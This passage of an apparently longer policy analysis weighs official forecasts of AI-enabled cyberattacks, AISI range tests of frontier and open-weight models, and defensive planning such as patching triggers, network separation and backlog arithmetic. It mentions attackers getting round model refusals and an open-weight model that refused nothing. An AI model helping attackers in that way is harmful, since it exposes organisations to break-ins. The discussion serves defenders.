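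AISI's forecasts cover only capability, and AISI has raised them repeatedly during 2026. If a forecaster uses the available evidence well, results should exceed the forecasts about as often as they fall short, so repeated upward revisions suggest that the earlier forecasts were systematically too low. This evidence is limited, however, because there have been only a few revisions and they were based on overlapping tests.

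### Whether anyone will be able to check the forecasts for 2028

The NCSC's forecast of a ransomware attack on critical infrastructure is more specific than earlier forecasts, but "by 2028" could mean by the start of that year or by the end, which are 14 and 26 months from November 2026. If "highly likely" means 85%, and the chance is the same every month, the monthly chance of such an attack is about 13% over the shorter period and about 7% over the longer one. An electricity company deciding how soon to replace old equipment would want to know which date the NCSC meant.

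Whether the forecast comes true also depends on what counts as "AI-powered malware". The term could mean malware that consults an AI model while it runs, which Mandiant has already found. It could also be defined more broadly to include malware that an AI model wrote. Investigators often can't recognise AI-written malware, so under the broader definition the forecast could come true without anyone knowing.

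Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, gave a more urgent warning when he launched the review. Martin reports that Horne spoke of a "real prospect" of an unprecedented rise in cyber incidents in the coming months. "Real prospect" isn't one of the seven official terms, so it has no probability attached, and Horne won't clearly have been wrong if the rise doesn't come.

### Joint warnings from agencies and companies

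On 22 June 2026, the heads of six cyber agencies from the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the United States) signed a joint statement, *The AI shift in cyber risk*. They expected the strongest AI models to exceed the industry's expectations and transform both attack and defence, and wrote that "the timeline is not years, it is months".

Less than six months later, the prediction about capability had largely come true. Moonshot had published the weights of a model that matched Mythos 5 on AISI's cyber ranges, and the Astra models had solved a network that AISI expected to remain unsolved for much longer. The prediction about attacks was still unconfirmed in early November, when officials had not seen exploitation rise to match the surge in newly discovered flaws.

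In their statement to company boards, the Five Eyes cyber security agencies gave no probabilities, cited no studies, and acknowledged that the actions they recommended were not new. The statement is best read as evidence that the six well-informed officials who signed it were worried.

On 27 August, more than 100 signatories, including the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, warned in an open letter of a "limited window" to strengthen defences, according to CBS News' *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window" to defend against AI* (2026). They said attackers might soon use AI against organisations ranging from hospitals to technology firms.

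Some of these signatories knew things outsiders didn't, since OpenAI was already considering whether the unreleased Astra would meet its Critical threshold. They also sell the models and the tools to defend against them, so an alarming letter can help their business. "Limited window" is vague, as "real prospect" is, because it doesn't give a length. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights appeared about ten weeks after the letter, which suggests the window was already closing for some abilities.

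The International AI Safety Report, a scientific review by Bengio and colleagues published in February 2026, left open whether AI had increased the overall scale and severity of attacks. Two years earlier, the NCSC had called an increase in both almost certain.

The two positions are compatible if the increase is real but too small to see in public data, or if the NCSC has secret evidence of it. They may also differ because a scientific review has to show its evidence for an effect, while an intelligence agency can reason that if AI makes attackers more efficient, there will be more attacks than there would be without it. That reasoning is plausible but very hard to test.

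Bengio and colleagues found that AI couldn't reliably carry out long attacks alone. Within a year, AISI's tests showed that it had become capable of doing so. The finding was specific enough for tests to overturn, whereas a warning about a "limited window" is too vague to disprove.

### The more cautious views

Some observers think AI is getting better at hacking but see no sudden break. The NCSC's December blog post, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), takes the opposite view in its title. Epoch AI's review of Mythos Preview found a clear jump in exploiting known flaws but not in finding new ones. A steady trend isn't necessarily reassuring, since the abilities AISI measures were already doubling every few months before Mythos Preview.

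The NCSC itself makes the other cautious argument, that ordinary weaknesses explain most breaches. Constantin reports that in the year to August 2026, 88% of incidents at large organisations began with attackers exploiting software exposed to the internet, sending phishing messages, logging in to real accounts or abusing remote access services. Even state-linked attackers often relied on flaws that already had a patch. Horne told RUSI's audience in June that far too many significant incidents were possible because "the fundamentals are not in place".

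This is good evidence that most victims could have protected themselves with known methods, but weaker evidence that AI matters little. The NCSC expects attackers to use AI mainly to scale up existing tactics. If that is right, most break-ins will continue to begin in these four ways however much AI contributes, and telling a large effect of AI from a small one requires looking at the number and speed of attacks.

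ABC News reports that the NCSC thinks attackers are more likely to use AI for familiar kinds of attack than to find new vulnerabilities. The forecast is about hostile actors, so it does not conflict with the discovery a week earlier, with AI's help, of two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language behind about 70% of websites. Attackers can also use a new flaw in a familiar kind of attack, and in 2025 the agency predicted both that AI would improve existing methods and that skilled attackers would use it to find zero-days.

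The NCSC is also fairly optimistic about the long run. According to Martin, it believes the "structural advantage will remain with defenders" because they own their systems, can monitor and change them, and can decide what counts as normal behaviour. The agency adds that this advantage is "not a given" and requires investment. Its argument is much stronger for a bank with a security team than for a company that doesn't know which machines it has connected to the internet.

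### How much weight these judgements deserve

Official assessments mainly add secret information. The NCSC combines classified intelligence with industry knowledge, academic research and open sources. Tech Monitor reports that Pat McFadden, then a UK minister, said the government was declassifying an intelligence assessment when he presented the May 2025 assessment. Agencies may know about intrusions that victims never disclosed, and they can learn what hostile states intend. The judgement that China highly likely intends to use AI against infrastructure could not come from model tests, such as AISI's measurements of whether a model can cross a network.

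The UK government has also used AI to look for weaknesses in its own networks, in a trial called Project DROMOS. Martin reports that the trial was meant to last four weeks, but the government extended it to live systems, where it found hundreds of potential security problems, some of them critical.

When an agency keeps its evidence secret, outsiders can't follow its reasoning. If the NCSC calls something highly likely, readers can't tell whether it relied on an intercepted message or a public benchmark, so they don't know which new facts should change their minds.

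Counting signatures also overstates how independent the warnings are. Horne, who leads the NCSC, signed the Five Eyes statement, whose signatories stress how closely their agencies share information. The NCSC helped review the design of AISI's Zero Energy range. AISI tested OpenAI's models on that range, and OpenAI signed the open letter. Suppose each of six agencies has a 20% chance of being wrong. All six would be wrong about once in 16,000 cases if their errors were independent, but once in five if they all relied on the same evidence.

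Officials have a reason to overstate the risk, because the public will blame them more for an attack they failed to predict than for one they predicted that never came. The NCSC is also starting two AI defence projects with £130 million in total funding, and warnings help to justify such spending. The warnings may still be accurate, but these incentives make a record of past accuracy more useful. The NCSC could provide one without revealing secrets, by listing its earlier judgements in each new assessment and marking which had come true. Its May 2025 assessment didn't do this, although it built on the one from January 2024.

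## How defenders can plan while capability and safeguards both change

On 1 December 2026, the day AISI published its Zero Energy results, the NCSC urged all organisations to reassess their cyber risk. It considers any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier probably out of date, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). The NCSC wants organisations to connect fewer systems to the internet and to patch those that stay connected within hours instead of days.

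The NCSC thought it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise some British company networks, especially those that fall short of the government's basic security standards. It also thought defenders could probably detect such attacks. It didn't treat the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation.

The agency acknowledges that its advice isn't new, but old decisions about which risks to accept may now be wrong. Suppose a firm left a flaw unpatched in 2024 because only an expert working for weeks could have exploited it. That reason is weak now that a model can cross a hardened test network for a median of $168. According to Martin, NCSC head Richard Horne said in November that the danger came from flaws organisations had tolerated for too long, not from new kinds of attack.

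### Measures that work against any attacker

Disconnecting a system from the internet closes one way in for both human intruders and AI agents. For each system that has to stay online, the NCSC suggests asking whether the organisation knows it is there, maintains it quickly enough, can spot suspicious activity on it, and can isolate and restore it. Many systems can move behind a virtual private network (VPN), which admits only users who have signed in. The VPN device still faces the internet, and NHS England warns that such devices are highly attractive to attackers. Moving 20 systems behind one VPN leaves one device to patch urgently instead of 20, but a flaw in that device could expose everything behind it.

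A patch also works against every attacker, but it can come too late. *CISA Tells US Agencies to Fix Security Bugs* (2026) quotes figures that CISA published in 2021 on the small share of flaws that attackers exploited. Attackers used 42% of these flaws on the day of disclosure, 50% within two days and 75% within 28 days. Even an organisation that patched on the second day could have been too late for about half of them, though most organisations had longer because the figures count use against anyone. The figures also date from before AI could help attackers much. They support the view of the NCSC's technology chief, Ollie Whitehouse, in Risky Business' *NCSC’s Ollie Whitehouse on surviving the "bugpocalypse"*, that "patch faster" can only help so much.

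Some attackers will get in despite an organisation's defences. NCSC New Zealand's *Frontier AI* (2026) therefore advises organisations to assume they will be compromised and to prepare to find and contain intruders.

Defenders can help contain an intruder by dividing the network into parts with checks between them, so that someone who takes over a receptionist's computer can't go straight to the payroll system. Zero Energy had separate parts and the Astra models crossed between them, so separation alone doesn't stop the strongest models, but it can slow them down. If it adds five hours to a 15.4-hour attack, and defenders have the 10% hourly chance of detection assumed earlier, the intruder's chance of escaping detection falls from about 20% to 12%. If nobody is watching, the extra five hours cost the attacker only about $55 in computing.

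Monitoring helps only if someone responds in time. The suspected ShinyHunters affiliates took over one company's cloud systems in about three hours, so an alert at midnight is of little use if nobody reads it until nine in the morning. An organisation needs someone on call, either on staff or from a contractor, who is allowed to disconnect a machine without asking a manager first.

Strong sign-in protects against stolen passwords, however the attacker got them. The NCSC recommends passkeys, which are cryptographic keys stored on a user's device that work only with the genuine website. A fake login page can't collect one, even if an AI-written email convinces the user to visit it. Where passkeys aren't available, a second login check is next best. Neither does much against an intruder who already controls the user's computer.

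Recovery depends on backups that attackers can't delete and that staff have practised restoring. Backups limit the damage from ransomware but don't help when a gang threatens to publish stolen data. To limit that harm, the organisation has to reduce the amount of sensitive data it keeps.

### Four cases

Defenders don't know how fast AI's hacking ability will grow or whether safeguards will hold. Here, safeguards "hold" if few attackers get hacking help from the strongest models and "fail" if many do, whether through stolen accounts, tricks that get past refusals, or open-weight models.

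If capability grows slowly, attackers keep roughly the tools they had in December 2026, which already include Kimi K3.1 Pro, as long as safeguards hold. If safeguards fail, attackers soon get something like the Astra models but little more for a while, so a firm that catches up can keep up.

If capability grows fast and safeguards hold, vetted defenders find flaws much faster than attackers do, and everyone else mainly has to keep up with the number of patches. If capability grows fast and safeguards fail, attackers often find flaws before the software maker does, so victims have no patch to install and have to rely on limiting the damage.

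The table gives a rough judgement for a medium-sized firm that starts with average security.

| Measure | Slow growth, safeguards hold | Slow growth, safeguards fail | Fast growth, safeguards hold | Fast growth, safeguards fail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fewer systems on the internet | Pays | Pays | Pays | Pays |
| Strong sign-in | Pays | Pays | Pays | Pays |
| Separated networks with basic monitoring | Pays | Pays | Pays | Pays |
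| Tested recovery | Pays | Pays | Pays | Pays |
| Much more capacity to install patches | Doubtful | Pays | Pays | Pays |
| Round-the-clock security staff | Doubtful | Pays | Doubtful | Pays |
| Early replacement of old equipment | Doubtful | Pays | Doubtful | Pays |

The first four measures are worth taking in every case because they also stop ordinary attacks. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre (2026) points out that criminals rarely need zero-days when so many organisations leave known flaws open. If AI capability grows fast, extra patching capacity is worth having even if safeguards hold, because defenders will find more flaws and release more patches, and each patch helps attackers find the flaw it fixes.

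For the doubtful measures, a firm can calculate how likely failure of the safeguards would have to be. Suppose round-the-clock staff cost £100,000 a year and would prevent average yearly losses of £35,000 if safeguards hold and £210,000 if they fail. If p is the probability that safeguards fail, the staff pay for themselves when

£35,000 × (1 − p) + £210,000 × p > £100,000

which is true when p is above about 37%. Nobody can estimate p precisely, but the firm only has to decide whether it is above or below that figure. It doesn't need any estimate of p to justify disconnecting a server that nobody uses.

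### Why safeguards can't be the plan

GPT-6 Astra refused far more trick requests in OpenAI's test than its predecessor, which makes hacking harder for people who rely on Astra. But it doesn't protect a firm against attackers who use Kimi K3.1 Pro, which refused nothing in AISI's tests, or no AI at all.

A firm also can't inspect or repair a developer's safeguards, and it may not hear about a failure until after attackers have exploited it. The failure would affect many organisations at once. Some incident-response companies were already turning clients away in October 2026, so a firm that had counted on safeguards might find nobody free to help.

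Safeguards still benefit defenders, mainly by delaying attackers. The warning time, four to seven months on AISI's July measurements, can be used to set deadlines:

latest start = hosted model's release + warning time − time the work takes

At that pace, an open-weight model as capable as GPT-6 Astra would arrive between January and April 2027, so a cautious firm would plan to be ready by 1 January. If disconnecting unneeded systems takes two weeks, the firm has to start by 18 December. If introducing passkeys takes two months, the firm should have started by 1 November. A six-month project to separate its networks should have started by 1 July, two months before OpenAI rated Astra as Critical.

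Even with a deadline of 1 April, the six-month project should have started on 1 October. If work takes longer than the warning time, a firm has to start it for general reasons, before a new hosted model appears. A late start is still worthwhile because the risk continues after an open-weight model arrives.

### Triggers agreed in advance

Shorter or more disruptive work can wait for a signal. An organisation chooses an observable event, decides in advance how it will respond, and gives someone the budget and authority to act. The levels below are suggestions.

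| Signal | Level that triggers action | Action agreed beforehand |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Range result | A model completes a hard range that has active human defenders | Rehearse the response to a fast intruder within a month, including at night |
| Capability rating | A developer gives a model its highest rating for hacking | Set deadlines from the warning time and review every risk the organisation has accepted |
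| Open-weight model | One solves Zero Energy | Disconnect any internet-facing system that staff can't patch within a day |
| Time to exploitation | Rapid7's median falls from five days to two | Install patches on internet-facing systems without waiting for the usual approval meeting |

The capability-rating trigger had already been met by December 2026, because OpenAI had rated both Astra models Critical, its highest level for hacking. A firm that adopts this table now should therefore carry out the second action immediately. It can then choose a higher level to watch for. For example, the next trigger could be the first model to solve an Elite challenge in Irregular's tests, since GPT-6 Astra solved none.

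Some signals come earlier than others. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra as Critical in September, but AISI's range result appeared in December. Constantin reports that AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, so more than two weeks passed before defenders could read about it. Figures on time to exploitation come even later, because companies usually publish them for a whole year. An organisation can make cheap preparations in response to early signals, but it may want to wait for an open-weight model before taking a useful system offline.

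Signals can also be misleading. Rapid7's median, for example, depends partly on how quickly CISA lists exploited flaws. The organisation should therefore choose a response it wouldn't regret much after a false alarm. Missing a signal may do more damage, and the Five Eyes cyber security agencies warn that assumptions about cyber risk can go out of date within months. Reviewing the plan every three months, even if no trigger has occurred, would limit that damage.

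### A patching backlog

Suppose a firm receives 30 urgent patches a month and can install 20. After six months, 60 are waiting:

backlog = starting backlog + months × (new patches − patches installed)

If the firm installs patches in the order they arrive, a new one now waits three months. The firm then halves the number of systems it exposes to the internet, which also halves the number of new urgent patches, to 15 a month. It can still install 20 a month, so the backlog shrinks by five a month and clears in 12 months. The table compares this with other choices over the same period.

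| Choice | New urgent patches a month | Installed a month | Backlog after 12 months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No change | 30 | 20 | 180 |
| Staff install a quarter more | 30 | 25 | 120 |
| Halve the exposed systems | 15 | 20 | 0 |
| Halve the exposed systems, but AI doubles the flaws found | 30 | 20 | 180 |
| Automation doubles installations | 30 | 40 | 0, after 6 months |
| Both, and AI doubles the flaws found | 30 | 40 | 0, after 6 months |

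Hiring more people only slows the growth of the backlog. Halving the number of exposed systems stops it, unless AI-assisted discovery doubles the number of flaws and cancels the benefit. This is a realistic danger. NHS England issued an alert about one Microsoft release that fixed 137 vulnerabilities.

The example assumes that urgent patches are spread evenly across the exposed systems. If the firm disconnects only systems that rarely need patches, it gains much less. The example also assumes that all 60 waiting patches stay urgent. If half are for systems the firm has disconnected, those 30 can wait for routine maintenance, and the urgent backlog clears in six months.

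Sorting patches by risk can help sooner. In June 2026, CISA (2026) ordered US federal agencies to fix high-risk flaws quickly and allowed them to defer low-risk ones. CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* lists the four criteria: the flaw affects a system the public can reach, attackers can fully automate its exploitation, it lets them take control, and there is evidence that someone is already exploiting it. If any single flaw meets all four, the agency has three days to fix it and must check whether an intruder has already used it.

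At one large agency, only 1% of flaws had to be fixed within three days, and 60% could wait for the next system upgrade. If that agency is typical, many of the patches that organisations call urgent are not urgent. But Tod Beardsley, who used to run CISA's list of exploited flaws, expects three-day deadlines to be frequent and doubts that more than a hundred agencies can meet them. Organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on that list in 2025, down from 38% the year before.

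The three-day limit also allows more time than the NCSC's advice to patch internet-facing systems within hours. CISA considered agencies' limited money and competing priorities when it chose three days over 24 hours. In 2024, according to The Stack, the NCSC suggested five days for internet-facing systems and a week for operating systems and applications. An organisation that can't meet the new target everywhere can start at the edge of its network and work inwards, as the NCSC recommended in May (*UK's NCSC warns of ‘wave of patches’*, Computer Weekly).

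### Automation, outages and cost

Automation is the only realistic way for most organisations to patch within hours. Software makers increasingly offer hotpatching, which fixes a running program without restarting the machine. Microsoft began enabling it by default in one of its Windows update services in May 2026. The NCSC recommends using such features where suppliers provide them.

The main objection to fast patching is that it causes outages. An update can break other software, and automation can spread the mistake to every machine before anyone notices. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and disrupted airlines and hospitals. The update changed the company's detection rules and was not a security patch, but a bad patch could spread the same way.

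Installing a patch on a small group of machines first prevents much of this harm. Suppose a firm with 1,000 computers installs 20 patches a month, and one patch in 200 makes computers crash, so it can expect a bad patch about every ten months. If the firm patches every machine at once, all 1,000 crash. If it first tests each patch on 50 varied machines for four hours, a bad patch crashes only those 50, and the firm can still install good patches everywhere within the day. The test won't catch a fault that appears only after a week, or one that affects only machines unlike those in the test group.

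Whether the remaining outages are acceptable depends on their cost. If an outage costs £20,000 and a break-in £500,000, faster patching is worthwhile as long as it prevents more than one break-in for every 25 outages it causes. The ratio would be quite different for a hospital, where an outage may delay treatment.

Automatic updates also give attackers a way in if they can tamper with the updates. NCSC New Zealand notes that malware called Shai-Hulud has compromised major open-source packages. A company that installs every new version immediately would install a compromised one just as quickly. It can reduce this risk by installing only security fixes immediately and waiting a few days before installing other updates.

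Giving defensive AI agents more freedom is harder. Martin reports that Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, argued in September that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can, so AI-assisted attacks would probably grow. If a company's own agent crashes a server, the company may have to stop work, whereas an attacker would lose only one opportunity. One compromise is to let the agent take steps that are easy to undo, such as disconnecting a laptop for 15 minutes, and have a person approve anything more drastic. NCSC New Zealand recommends giving AI tools that search for flaws only the access they need, preferably in a test environment. The misuse of Binance's internal AI tool is a good reason to limit other AI tools' access in the same way.

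All of this costs money that many organisations have avoided spending. In *Preparing for a ‘vulnerability patch wave’* (2026), the NCSC calls the result "technical debt", a backlog of expensive problems left by choosing short-term gains over sturdy products. In *Cyber chief* (2026), it says "tech on the cheap" has left organisations exposed. Disconnecting unused systems is usually among the cheapest steps, and it also reduces patching costs.

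### What different organisations can do

A small firm rarely has anyone to install patches at night. It can rent services such as email and file storage from a large provider that patches them itself, turn on automatic updates for everything else, and require passkeys. Cyber Essentials, the UK government's baseline security scheme, covers most of the basics, and its rules became stricter in April 2026, according to Ingenio Tech's *Cyber Essentials Vulnerability Management*.

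Many small firms also depend on an outside IT company, which has to install the same patch for every client. Greater Birmingham Chambers (2026) warn that attackers no longer take 14 days to exploit a flaw, though many organisations still need that long to patch it. A client can ask its IT company how long it takes to install a patch after release. It should also ask how the company protects its own accounts, because an intruder who takes over one of them may be able to reach every client.

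Hospitals can restart some equipment overnight but can hardly ever switch off other equipment. NHS England's alert about a flaw in NetScaler, a widely used remote-access product, shows why the equipment that can be restarted needs fast patching. After someone published a working exploit, researchers saw attackers try it on decoy systems called honeypots. A hospital can patch remote-access devices within hours and isolate the scanners it can't patch. It also has to agree with doctors beforehand which systems security staff may disconnect, and practise treating patients without them, because a hasty disconnection could do as much harm as an intruder.

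A factory or water company may stop its machinery for maintenance only once a year, so advice to patch within hours is of little use for its control systems. It can instead remove unneeded remote access, install one-way links that let readings out but no commands in, and keep enough trained staff to run the plant by hand for a few days. When money for replacements is limited, equipment that has to stay connected should come first. The NCSC advises organisations to assume that any internet-facing system they can't scan, patch or monitor may already be compromised.

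Software makers can protect every customer with one change. The NCSC wants them to use memory safety, which rules out a common type of flaw, and containment, which limits what an intruder can reach through a flawed program. NCSC New Zealand advises fixing the causes behind whole classes of flaws instead of correcting individual flaws one at a time. Makers that already find flaws faster than they repair them would gain more from extra engineers than from another AI search. Software makers can also release security fixes separately from new features, which gives customers less reason to fear that a patch will break something.

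Governments can set deadlines and require suppliers to meet them. CISA's directive binds only federal agencies, which had 180 days, until 7 December 2026, to meet its time limits. But FedRAMP (2026), the US programme that approves cloud services for government use, made matching rules mandatory by the same date, so similar requirements also apply to private companies. In June, the UK government (2026) widened one of its patching standards to cover the systems an organisation exposes as well as the patches it installs.

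Such rules achieve little if public bodies lack the staff to follow them. *Government slammed for 'complacent' cyber resilience stance* (Kelly, 2026) reports that a House of Lords committee has criticised the British government's preparations, and that a later survey of MPs found concern that the country is unprepared. The survey measures MPs' opinions, not the defences of any hospital or council. Governments could get better evidence by timing how long public bodies take to patch internet-facing systems and to restore a service from backups. They could also help everyone else plan by publishing test results sooner. AISI's comparison of Kimi K3.1 Pro with Mythos 5 came out a month after Kimi became publicly available to download.
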